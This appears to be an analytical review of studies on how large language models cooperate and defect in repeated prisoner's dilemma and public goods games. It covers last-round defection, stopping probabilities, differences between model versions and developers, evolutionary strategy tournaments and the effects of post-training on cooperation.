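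Someone has to cooperate first to end a run of mutual defection. In the game that Tirapongprasert and colleagues used, with its 70% chance of another round, a player stuck in mutual defection with tit-for-tat can expect 1/0.3 = 3.33 more points if it keeps defecting. If it cooperates now, it earns 0 in this round and 3 in every later one, which is worth 0.7 × 3/0.3 = 7 points. If the opponent turns out to be one that always defects, cooperating once and then giving up is worth 0.7 × 3.33 = 2.33 points, a loss of only 1. Let q be the probability that the opponent plays tit-for-tat and 1 − q the probability that it always defects. Trying to restore cooperation is worthwhile when

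7q + 2.33(1 − q) > 3.33, which means q > 0.21.

A player in this position should therefore offer cooperation even if it thinks the opponent is probably hostile. The DeepSeek model often defected instead. In the last ten rounds, the probability it assigned to the correct answer, tit-for-tat, still averaged 0.43, but this average combines games where it was nearly certain of tit-for-tat with games where it had almost ruled that strategy out. When it had almost ruled out tit-for-tat, it erred more in identifying the opponent than in choosing its move.

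Partners that forgive quickly can also draw more cooperation from some models, but not all. Jung and colleagues set up groups of five players, all running on the same model, and in some groups told two of them to treat occasional defections as mistakes, punish them briefly and then cooperate again. The players without this instruction cooperated 14 points more often in the mixed groups when the model was Qwen and 12 points more often when it was DeepSeek. Olmo's rate rose by 1 point, while Gemma's fell by 9 and Llama's by 12. The gains for Qwen and DeepSeek are what ordinary reciprocity would produce, since even a tit-for-tat player would cooperate more in a group where it met fewer defections. Reciprocity doesn't explain the falls for Gemma and Llama, which match the weak or reversed response to exploitation that both models showed against the extortionate and generous scripts.

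## Whether models defect when the end is near

When a prompt gives the number of rounds, some models defect in the last round and others cooperate to the end. Researchers have not yet seen a model start defecting earlier because it expects its opponent to defect at the end, though few experiments gave a model a good reason to do so. Models also differ in whether they cooperate less when each round is more likely to be the last.

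These three behaviours require different reasoning. A player can defect only in the last round just by noticing that no round follows. Unravelling, in which defection spreads backwards from the last round, also requires the player to predict the opponent's last move. When the game has a fixed probability of stopping after each round, no round is known to be the last, so the player has to compare the gain from defecting now with the probable loss later.

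A model could calculate each response from the payoffs, or it could recall from its training text that players should defect in the last round. Defecting in the last round would favour the view that the model calculates, while cooperating to the end would better fit the view that it draws on its training text.

### How people play

People tend to cooperate early in a game of known length and stop near the end. Affonso cites experiments in which 10% to 20% of people still cooperated in the last round. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, cite a 2018 study of human games in which cooperation was high at first and broke down in the late rounds.

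A 2005 experiment by Pedro Dal Bó compared games with a known last round with games that ended at random but had the same number of rounds on average. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) used that experiment as the benchmark for a study of six models. The table gives the percentage of people's choices that were C.

| Rounds (exact or average) | Known ending | Random ending | Continuation probability δ of the random ending |
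| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.34 | 9.17 | 0 |
| 2 | 10.11 | 27.41 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 21.43 | 37.64 | 0.75 |

When people knew the game would last two rounds, they cooperated no more than in a single-round game. One step of backward reasoning would produce this result, because a player who expects a defection in round two has no reason to cooperate in round one. When people knew there would be four rounds, cooperation doubled, so at least some people didn't reason all the way back from the last round to the first.

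When games ended at random, cooperation rose gradually with the probability of continuing, δ. Zheng and colleagues give the payoffs as 100, 65, 35 and 10, so grim trigger can sustain cooperation once δ reaches 35/65, or about 0.54. People cooperated in 27% of their choices when δ was just below this threshold, and in only 38% when it was well above.

Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4o, o1, two Claude models and two DeepSeek models under the same conditions. Like people, the models cooperated more when further rounds were possible, but they applied such rules more rigidly than people did and adjusted less to changes in the game. Determining whether a model defected only in the last round requires a record of each round, not just a cooperation rate averaged over the whole game.

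### A known tenth round

Pal and colleagues had their five models play ten-round games in all 15 pairings, including each model against a copy of itself. They told the models either that the game would last at least ten rounds or that it would last exactly ten. When told "at least ten", every model cooperated in every round. When told "exactly ten", GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game but never earlier, while the other four still cooperated throughout.

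GPT-5's plan earned it 32 points against each of the other models, which earned 27. Against a copy of itself, it earned 28, two fewer than if both had cooperated to the end. That was the only game in which a player had a good reason to defect sooner. A copy that predicted the other's defection in round ten could have defected in round nine as well and earned 8 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 30 points. Neither copy did, so GPT-5 showed no sign of unravelling.

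The other models' cooperation is harder to explain, because the last of the ten rounds has the same incentives as a game with only one round. In Pal and colleagues' single-game control, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o always defected and Gemini 2.5 Pro usually did, but all three cooperated in round ten, and only Llama 3.3 cooperated in both the control and the final round.

One obvious difference is that by round ten the prompt listed nine rounds of mutual cooperation. The models may have been repaying good treatment or continuing the pattern in the text. Showing them the same tenth round with a mixed record, or with only the ninth round visible, would help separate these explanations. The ability to reason before answering can't alone explain why GPT-5 chose differently, since Gemini 2.5 Pro has it too.

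### Ten-round games against scripts

Affonso's prompts also gave the total number of rounds, and he published cooperation rates for each round. For seven of the larger models, the table shows the percentage of matches in which the model cooperated in selected rounds.

| Model | Matches | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 8 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 100 | 79.2 | 62.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
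| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71 | 100 | 74.6 | 62.0 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 100 | 75.6 | 64.4 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 100 | 73.6 | 65.5 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 86.9 | 65.6 | 54.1 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 62.5 | 41.1 | 32.1 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68 | 89.7 | 57.4 | 50.0 | 47.1 | 1.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 33 of its 61 matches in round nine and in none in round ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 stopped almost as abruptly, from a lower level. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 40 of 72 matches in round nine and 41 in round ten. (Affonso's supplement gives only 7 to 20 matches per model for this analysis, but 56.9% can't come from so few matches and is exactly 41 out of 72.)

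Affonso compares Gemini's pattern to a 1982 model by the economist David Kreps and colleagues, in which a player cooperates to build a reputation and then exploits the trust it has gained. A much simpler rule, to reciprocate until round ten and then defect, would produce the same moves. He also notes that the Gemini 3 models' written reasons mention trust and reputation up to round nine, then switch to words such as "defect" in round ten. But a text that ends in a defection will probably contain such words whether or not the model had planned to defect from the start.

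These matches can't show whether a model's cooperation would unravel backward from the last round. All seven models played only against scripts, and none of the scripts defects because the game is ending. Even a model that understood backward induction would defect only in round ten if it knew it was playing tit-for-tat. All seven models cooperated less in round nine than in round five, but this decline may come from opponents such as the random player, whose defections accumulate over a match.

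### Whether Claude cooperates for its own sake

The larger Claude models cooperated in 57% of their last rounds. Affonso suggests that they treat cooperation as a value in itself, but he allows that they may just not be inclined to reason backwards from the end. We can't tell from this figure which explanation is right, because it includes matches in which the opponent had already defected.

A player that pays no attention to the end of the game can still defect in many last rounds, simply by reciprocating. A perfect tit-for-tat player that met each of Affonso's 13 scripts once in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in about 73% of last rounds, again assuming that scripts open with cooperation unless he specifies otherwise. Three of the scripts (always defect, suspicious tit-for-tat and reverse tit-for-tat) would defect in round nine, as would the random player half the time, and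 tit-for-tat would copy those defections in round ten. Grim trigger would cooperate in about 62% of last rounds.

Claude Opus 4.6's results are compatible with this kind of play. If it kept to its overall rates in round ten (92.8% after cooperation and 4.5% after defection), and a share q of its opponents had cooperated in round nine, its last-round cooperation rate would be

0.928q + 0.045(1 − q).

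This equals 56.9% when q is about 59%, so Claude played the last round like any other if roughly three in five opponents had just cooperated. If nearly all of them had, Claude must have defected against many cooperators.

Affonso doesn't report the opponents' moves in round nine separately, but his totals limit what they could have been. Claude cooperated after only about eight defections in all its matches, so at least 33 of its 41 cooperative moves in round ten must have followed an opponent's cooperation. The totals are less informative about its 31 defections in round ten, because Claude defected about 34 times after an opponent had cooperated, and many of those could have come in that round.

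The match against the script that always cooperates is more informative. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, the larger Claude models cooperated with it in every round, including round ten, when each could have gained 2 more points by defecting, with no risk of retaliation. Each model played this match only once.

Claude Opus 4.6 seems to reciprocate cooperation even when it has nothing more to gain. It almost never cooperated after a defection, so it does not seem to value cooperation regardless of what the other player does. Its reciprocation could reflect a norm of fairness, which its written reasons mention even in the last round, or a habit it follows in every round. A single game with no earlier rounds would be a useful test, because a player who values cooperation in itself should still cooperate. Claude Sonnet 4 defected every time in such a game, but it is an older model and had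 to answer with a single letter.

Claude's 57% is far above the 10% to 20% that Affonso cites for people, and Gemini 3 Pro's 0% is below that range. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the people played against other people, many of whom would have begun defecting before the last round, while most of the scripts keep cooperating with a player that cooperates. A fair comparison would include only last rounds that follow mutual cooperation.

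### When the players don't know the ending

A model can respond to a known ending only if the prompt reveals it. Pechon-Elkins and Chun discovered that their prompts hadn't. They tested seven models in four games, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs in which players could also make promises to each other. In the first version of their paper, they described a game of 7 to 15 rounds whose exact length was hidden but whose upper limit the players knew, and they counted the models' cooperation as a departure from backward induction.

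When Pechon-Elkins and Chun checked the transcripts, they found that every game had lasted exactly 15 rounds and that the prompts had given only the number of the current round, so the players could not reason backward from a known last round. The corrected version withdraws the comparison with backward induction and treats the game as having an unknown length, in which case cooperation can be an equilibrium if the players think the game is likely enough to continue.

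The models cooperated in 89% to 95% of their valid moves through round 15. Cooperation didn't decline just because the round number rose, and the same was true in Pal and colleagues' "at least ten" games. These results are a useful control, though they aren't evidence that the models ignore endings. If cooperation falls suddenly in a game of known length, the stated ending is therefore a more likely cause. However, the two sets of models differ, and the promises may have helped keep cooperation high.

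One trace of the old assumption remains in the corrected paper. To estimate how closely a model's choices follow the payoffs, Pechon-Elkins and Chun use a formula that gives less weight to future cooperation as the number of remaining rounds falls below ten, even though the players didn't know that number. They warn that the estimate only summarizes the fit and doesn't measure a model's rationality.

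They also found that a limit on reply length had made some models return empty answers, which their software silently replaced with fixed moves. An error like this could create or hide a last-round effect, for example if a model reasons longer in the final round and reaches the limit. The rates above exclude the replaced moves.

### Cooperation as the stopping probability rises

If a game can end at random after any round, players don't know which round is the last, but future rounds are still worth less to them. Pal and colleagues added a sentence to their prompt saying that the game would end after each round with probability w, which they set to 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5. Theory and human experiments suggest that players should become less forgiving as w rises. The last column shows whether each model's strategy was a Nash equilibrium.

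| Model | Change as w rose from 0.01 to 0.5 | Equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None; played Forgiver throughout | At no value |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None; played grim trigger throughout | At every value |
| GPT-4o | No steady trend after DD; between grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift | At all but 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cooperated less in round one and after CC | At no value |
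| GPT-5 | Cooperated less after DC and DD | At no value |

Gemini and GPT-5 changed in the direction that theory predicts, but neither ever reached an equilibrium. Llama didn't change at all, yet it was in equilibrium every time because none of the four values of w takes the game past grim trigger's threshold, although w = 0.5 is exactly at it. A player that already follows grim trigger doesn't need to change until the game passes that threshold, so a lack of response is not always a mistake.

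For Claude it was a mistake, because a constant defector gains more against Forgiver as games get shorter.

For two models, the mention of a stopping probability mattered more than its size. Llama played a generous form of tit-for-tat when the prompt described a game of "several rounds", but switched to grim trigger at all four stopping probabilities. GPT-4o played grim trigger under the "several rounds" prompt and moved towards win-stay, lose-shift when the prompt mentioned any chance of stopping. The prompt view explains this better than the strategy view, since a 1% chance of stopping hardly changes the incentives in a long game.

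Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated less when the game was more likely to stop, but it still cooperated in a tenth round that it knew was the last.

### A game too short for cooperation

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran a tournament in which each round had a 75% chance of being the last. The continuation probability (δ) was therefore 0.25, well below the thresholds for grim trigger (0.5) and tit-for-tat (2/3) under the usual payoffs. Games lasted 1.33 rounds on average. Against grim trigger, a player who always cooperates can expect 3/0.75 = 4 points per game, while one who always defects can expect 5 + 0.25/0.75 = 5.33.

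The table gives each model's overall cooperation rate in this tournament and in the two with longer games.

| Stopping chance | δ | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.90 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini's cooperation fell slightly while δ was above both thresholds and collapsed once δ was below them. This is some of the clearest evidence that a model can adjust its play to the expected length of a game. This adjustment also helped Gemini grow from two of the 24 players to 16, while GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third phase.

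GPT-4o mini retaliated in five of the six cases in the short games in which it had been exploited and the game went on, although Payne and Alloui-Cros describe its play in these games as pure, unconditional cooperation. About three-quarters of all moves in games this short are opening moves, which can't be reactions to the opponent's play. The 95.7% cooperation rate therefore shows mainly that GPT-4o mini kept cooperating on the first move, and six cases are too few to reveal much about its later responses.

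Payne and Alloui-Cros's explanation for this difference also depends partly on small numbers. They argue that Gemini took the length of the game into account more as games got shorter, while OpenAI's model did so less. In the tournament with a 75% stopping chance, Gemini mentioned the length in 146 of the 148 written reasons they counted, and OpenAI's model in 3 of 10. With only ten reasons, the 95% interval for OpenAI's model runs from about 11% to 60%. Its rates in the longer games, 58.3% with a 10% stopping chance and 42.6% with a 25% chance, are both inside that interval, so the apparent decline at the last step could be random variation.

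The share of Gemini's reasons that mentioned the length of the game didn't rise steadily with the stopping chance either. It fell from 64.6% at a 10% stopping chance to 55.0% at 25%, then rose to 98.6% at 75%. Only the rise fits the explanation.

A model can also mention the stopping probability without acting on it. In one game, GPT-4o mini noted the 75% chance that the game would end, then cooperated to build trust in case it continued. Gemini made a different error in the one counted reason where it mentioned the game's length and still cooperated. It calculated that the game would last four rounds on average, instead of 1.33. Four rounds would be correct for a 25% stopping chance, at which cooperation can be an equilibrium.

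Gemini's move matched its wrong estimate of the stopping chance, not the true one, and Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as a sign that the calculation determined the move. The error makes this better evidence than a reason that merely agrees with the move. But it is a single case, and Gemini may have been inclined to cooperate before it calculated the chance.

### Calculated or recalled

A model could recall that short games call for defection without working out a threshold. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, argues that models do something like this. Level-k theory sorts players by how many steps ahead they reason about others. A level-0 player doesn't reason about others, a level-1 player plays the best response to level-0 players, and so on. Teo hypothesizes that a model retrieves a fixed level for each type of game and keeps to it throughout the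 game.

Teo, an independent researcher, tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters in a public goods game, a dilemma for more than two players. In each of ten rounds, four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player, so a player who contributes one token loses 0.6 tokens but raises the group's total by 0.6. As in the prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player does best by contributing nothing in the last round.

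The models contributed more when the game had an indefinite length than when it had a known one, but they didn't cut their contributions in the last round. Their contributions stayed level or rose during a game, regardless of model size. People in this game start by contributing about half their tokens and then contribute less and less. Teo concludes that the models recognised the type of ending but took no account of how close it was.

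This fits Pal and colleagues' finding that merely mentioning a stopping probability changed how some models played. But the first half of Teo's result doesn't separate recall from reasoning, because Teo predicts in one place that a model that recalls its answer will respond to the difference between known and indefinite endings, and in another that only a model that reasons will. The lack of a drop in cooperation in the last round is stronger evidence, but it points to a simpler failure than a lack of backward induction, because a player can see that giving is costly in the last round without reasoning back from it. Teo's study is also a working draft about small, older models, and the results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro show that its findings don't hold for every model.

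Those newer models could be defecting in the last round because they recall standard textbook advice. Researchers could test this by changing the game so that the familiar advice is wrong. If the temptation payoff were 3.5 instead of 5, grim trigger could sustain cooperation from a δ of 0.5/2.5 = 0.2, so two players could cooperate in equilibrium even with a 75% chance of stopping after each round. A model that has learned to defect in short games would still defect, while one that calculates the threshold would have a reason to try cooperating.

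A similar test would work for known endings. The prompt could state that the opponent plays tit-for-tat for nine rounds and then defects in round ten whatever happens. With the usual payoffs, a player who first defects in round ten earns 28 points, and one who first defects in round nine earns 30. A model that only applies a memorized rule to defect in the last round would cooperate until round ten.

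## Whether the behaviour carries over to other models and versions

A model's cooperation rate does not reliably predict its successor's. The rate has risen or fallen by 20 percentage points or more between consecutive versions of the same product. Nearly all tested models cooperate more often after an opponent cooperates than after it defects, so the direction of the response is more stable, but the size of that difference also changes between versions.

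Models given the same prompt play differently, so the differences must come from the models themselves. It is harder to tell what causes them, because a new model may differ from the previous one in size, data and training methods all at once.

### Successive versions of the same product

Affonso made the widest comparison, giving 25 models the same prompts. The table shows his cooperation rates for seven product lines, from the oldest version to the newest. The rates pool all ten of his cooperation games, not only the prisoner's dilemmas.

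| Product line | Cooperation rate by version |
| --- | --- |
| GPT Nano | 4.1: 15.1%; 5: 1.5% |
| GPT Mini | 4o: 50.3%; 4.1: 38.5%; 5: 6.3% |
| GPT, full size | 4.1: 53.7%; 5.3: 23.0%; 5.4: 48.4% |
| Gemini Flash | 2.0: 8.3%; 2.5: 28.5%; 3: 56.8% |
| Gemini Pro | 3: 56.2%; 3.1: 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 4.5: 69.0%; 4.6: 70.9% |
| Claude Opus | 4.5: 70.4%; 4.6: 71.5% |

Affonso's main result for OpenAI is a fall in cooperation from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, which is a smaller size of model. Cooperation still fell by 44 points between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, so size explains little of the drop. GPT-5 Mini defected in 93.7% of its moves, about 1.9 times as often as GPT-4o Mini, which defected in 49.7%. Affonso warns that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often, but 33 is the ratio between the cooperation rates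 of GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano.

OpenAI's larger models show no steady decline. GPT-5.4 cooperated about twice as often as GPT-5.3 and nearly as often as GPT-4.1. Google's rise from 8.3% to 56.8% isn't steady either, because Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 20 points less than Gemini 3 Pro. The 95% intervals don't overlap between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 or between the two Gemini models, although the models in each pair didn't complete the same number of matches. None of the models named in this section was released since mid-2026, and with changes this large between neighbouring versions, these rates can't be assumed to hold for models that were.

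Claude's cooperation rates barely changed from version 4.5 to 4.6, but that is the only version change they cover. Play can also change while the average stays stable. Sonnet's overall rate rose by 2 points between these versions, while its cooperation in the last round rose from 32.2% to 58.9%.

Google's Flash models became more cooperative and more conditional from version 2.0 to 2.5 to 3. Their cooperation rate after an opponent cooperated rose from 12.5% to 54.0% to 83.6%. After a defection, it rose from 6.1% to 11.1% and then fell to 0.3%, so the most cooperative of the three models is also the least forgiving. GPT-4.1 Mini cooperated less overall than GPT-4o Mini, but its cooperation depended more on what the opponent did. It cooperated 62.9% of the time after cooperation and 5.6% after defection, while GPT-4o Mini's rates were 67.2% and 18.3%. GPT-5 Mini showed much less reciprocity,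 with rates of 10.5% and 2.8%.

### Size, generation and developer

Within a generation, OpenAI's larger models cooperated more. The cooperation rate was 15.1% for GPT-4.1 Nano, 38.5% for Mini and 53.7% for the full model, though the full model played only against scripted opponents. But Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the larger Gemini 3 Pro cooperated equally often.

*LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, reports the same effect of model size across many more models. More than 100 models played about 10,000 games in a round-robin, and smaller models tended to defect more than larger ones in the same series. The round-robin makes the models easier to compare because each one meets nearly the same opponents. But 100 models form 4,950 pairs, so each pair played only about twice, and the post gives no rates for individual models. Players could also try to persuade each other, so larger models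 may have defected less because they were better at negotiating.

Affonso writes that the developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than size or generation does, but the table he cites lists each developer's averages and ranges and doesn't compare these factors. In a rough calculation from his published rates for the 20 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, grouping by developer accounts for about 36% of the variance in cooperation, and grouping by his cheap and expensive categories accounts for about 38%. The price categories roughly follow size, but they also separate models that played each other from models that played only scripts, so neither percentage isolates the effect of a single factor.

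Some results hold across studies of the same models. GPT-4o Mini forgave more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash in all four of Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments for which both have results, and again in Affonso's games (18.3% against 11.1%). But the order reversed for the two companies' newer models in Affonso's data, where GPT-5 Mini cooperated in 6.3% of its moves and Gemini 3 Flash in 56.8%. A profile of one model therefore shouldn't be extended to everything its developer makes.

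Affonso suggests that the high and similar rates of the larger Claude models come from constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with feedback based on written principles. This is a conjecture. He acknowledges that the cause can't be identified by observing finished models, and his comparison never changes only the training method.

### Strategies that compete in an evolving population

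Another group of studies tests whether the strategies that models write in advance carry over from one version to the next. Willis and co-authors (2025) began this work in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, which become Python programs.
2. All 75 programs play each other in matches of 1,000 rounds.
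3. The researchers simulate a population of 12 players. Each player has one of the three attitudes and draws a random strategy of that type for every match.
4. One player at a time is copied, with better chances for higher scores, and the copy replaces a random player. This continues until all 12 have the same attitude.

Each simulation started with four players of each of the three attitudes, so aggressive players would take over in a third of the simulations if scores made no difference. They took over in only 13% to 19% of simulations with GPT-4o and 4% to 16% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on the prompt.

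In this experiment, the cooperative and neutral strategies usually beat the aggressive ones. Willis and co-authors call this a cooperative bias, but it doesn't show that a model prefers to cooperate, because the prompt tells it which attitude to adopt. Any model that can write a retaliating strategy should produce the same result in matches this long. In a large population that otherwise always defects, tit-for-tat outscores the defectors once it makes up more than about 0.05% of the players.

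### What changed in newer models

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote strategies under three prompts: a direct one, one that disguised the game as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation, and one that had the model criticise and rewrite its first answer. In balanced populations, aggressive players won 2% to 27% of the simulations, below the one-third baseline in all 12 combinations of model and prompt.

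The bias against aggressive strategies carried over. Zúñiga Bolívar also reports that cooperative players won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations. This count is less informative, because cooperative and neutral strategies often behave almost identically. Under the direct prompt, Claude's cooperative and neutral strategies cooperated with each other in over 99% of rounds, and each type won 49% of the simulations.

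He concludes from the balanced population without errors that Claude's basic disposition is stable across generations, but the other conditions don't support this. The table gives the percentage of simulations that aggressive players won under the direct prompt. In the last two columns, aggressive players start with eight of the 12 places. "Errors" means that each move has a 10% chance of flipping.

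| Model | Balanced | Balanced, errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 15 | 36 | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 24 | 12 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 16 | 66 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 14 | 22 | 52 |

With an aggressive majority, the newer Claude's strategies did much better than the older one's when every move went as intended, and much worse when moves could flip. Zúñiga Bolívar measures sensitivity to errors by how far cooperative wins fall in the balanced population, averaged over the three prompts. On that measure the newer Claude seems more robust, with a fall of 6 points compared with the older one's 13, but he doesn't count the difference as established because it could be due to chance.

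Even the large differences in the table could come from the particular strategies each model happened to write. Each simulation ran 500 times, but each model wrote only one set of 75 strategies per prompt. More runs reduce the role of luck in the simulation, but they don't show how much a second set of strategies from the same model would differ.

He names the developer as the factor most strongly associated with the outcome, but the prompt had at least as large an effect on some models. With an aggressive majority and no errors, aggressive players won between 12% and 36% of the simulations across the four models under the direct prompt. For Claude alone, changing the prompt moved this figure from 12% to 59%. The 59% figure came from the prompt that asked for criticism and a rewrite. That prompt raised the scores of aggressive strategies relative to cooperative ones in all four models, as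 it had in the original study.

Other experiments with evolving populations have given different results for newer models. Zúñiga Bolívar cites later work by Willis and co-authors in which newer models led to worse outcomes in populations of hundreds of players. That work used a different selection process and a larger population, and he leaves open which difference explains the disagreement.

### Models from Chinese developers

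In the experiments above, a model from the same company translated each set of strategies into code, so a difference between companies could have come from the translators' coding skill. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) removed this problem in *Not a Monolith* by using GPT-5.4 Mini to translate the strategies of four Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1.

Aggressive strategies again did poorly, winning between 1% and 23% of the simulations across all 12 combinations in balanced populations without errors. Cooperative strategies won most often in only six of the 12. Zúñiga Bolívar compares this with nine of 12 for Western models, although his paper on those models reports ten. The difference from six isn't statistically significant in either case.

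It may also be unrelated to the models. When a DeepSeek model retranslated eight of the 75 strategies in each set, the most frequent winner changed in five of the 12 combinations, always between cooperative and neutral. The count rose from six to nine. The share of aggressive wins changed by no more than 4 percentage points.

His main conclusion is that the Chinese developers differ from each other. Under the direct prompt, four of the six pairs of models differed significantly in how often aggressive players won. But the results for all eight newer models show that a high share of aggressive wins can have a surprising cause.

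| Model | Aggressive strategies' cooperation with each other | Aggressive wins, balanced | Aggressive wins, aggressive majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 2% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1% | 2% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 14% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0% | 1% | 19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3% | 2% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12% | 9% | 37% |
| GLM-5.1 | 28% | 8% | 45% |

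The aggressive players that did best were those with the least aggressive strategies. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive players earned about 2 points a round against each other, while Claude's earned 1, so Gemini's survived more easily. A population that ends up all aggressive may therefore still cooperate often, and a model that produces more of these populations isn't necessarily more hostile.

Zúñiga Bolívar also argues that cooperative tendencies are set at the level of the developer, but he tested only one model from each Chinese company, so he can't tell whether a second DeepSeek model would resemble the first. There is reason for caution, because Google's two models differ by 12 points in their share of aggressive wins in the balanced population, while the most different Chinese models differ by 8.

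### The same model before and after post-training

Finished products differ in too many other ways to show what one stage of training does. *CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares three saved versions from each of seven families of open-weight models, 21 versions in all. The first had only learned to continue text (pretraining), the second had also trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and the third had trained further on preferences or rewards. The models are small, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

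Some models cooperate less when they can see more of the past, an effect that *The Memory Curse* had called the "memory curse". Liu and colleagues tested whether post-training, meaning all training after pretraining, makes this decline larger. Copies of each version played seven games for 200 rounds. The prompt gave a 99% chance of another round and showed either the last two rounds or the last 40.

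One of the games is a prisoner's dilemma for three players. In one version, each player can give up 0.6 points so that the other two gain 0.6 points each. Everyone ends a round with 2.6 points if all three give and 2 if nobody does, while a player who keeps its points when the other two give ends with 3.2. The table shows the percentage of cooperative moves with 40 visible rounds, averaged over the seven families.

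| Points given to others for each point paid | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained only | 54.3 | 52.9 | 53.7 | 54.3 |
| After example answers | 15.9 | 12.6 | 13.6 | 13.4 |
| After preferences or rewards | 11.7 | 8.9 | 9.3 | 8.7 |

The payoffs didn't force the trained models to defect. The calculation used for the two-player game shows that grim trigger can sustain cooperation when the continuation probability is at least 1 divided by the number in the top row. The highest such threshold is 91%, well below the stated continuation probability of 99%.

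Lengthening the visible record from two rounds to 40 also reduced cooperation in this game more after post-training. The effect was more negative in models trained on example answers than in pretrained models, and more negative still after training on preferences or rewards.

Averaged over this game and five other two-action games, the longer record lowered cooperation by 1.2 points in pretrained models, 8.1 points after training on example answers and 10.9 points after the last training stage. Training on example answers therefore accounts for most of the difference, but the size of its effect is uncertain because there are only seven model families. The 95% interval for the extra decline it produced runs from about 0.2 to 13.7 points, and one family, InternLM2, showed the opposite effect.

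Cooperation may have declined only slightly in pretrained models because many of them hardly responded to the game. It didn't fall in five of the seven. In a game where players contribute to a shared pool, three of those five cooperated more than 98% of the time whatever the payoffs, and a fourth stayed at about 48%, close to chance. A model that always gives the same answer can't react to a longer record. Post-training may have made models start responding to their partners, and the decline in cooperation may be a side effect.

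Liu and colleagues suggest that such a side effect could arise if players stop cooperating after a defection and are slow to resume. Each player's response then gives the others a reason to defect, and a longer record keeps old defections visible. The researchers don't measure retaliation and forgiveness separately, so this is only a possible mechanism.

In the model families that Liu and colleagues tested, post-training lowered average cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by about 40 points, which is evidence against the idea that post-training generally teaches models to cooperate. Zúñiga Bolívar suggests that Claude's strategies stayed cooperative because its training penalises behaviour resembling defection. Both could be right, since none of the families Liu and colleagues tested went through Anthropic's training.

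Liu and colleagues also gave the models identical records of past play and changed only the prompt's description of future play. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated 64% of the time when told there was a 99% chance of another round, and 61% when told the round was the last. The difference was about 5 points in post-trained models and −1 in pretrained ones, but it varied so much between model families that it could be zero in all of them.

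The Nemotron-Cascade family has seven saved stages instead of three, so its results cover later training. Reinforcement learning on instruction following raised average cooperation in the six games, both in single decisions and in repeated play, but the longer record still lowered cooperation more than it had in the pretrained model. Later training can therefore restore a model's cooperation rate without removing its stronger reaction to a long record.
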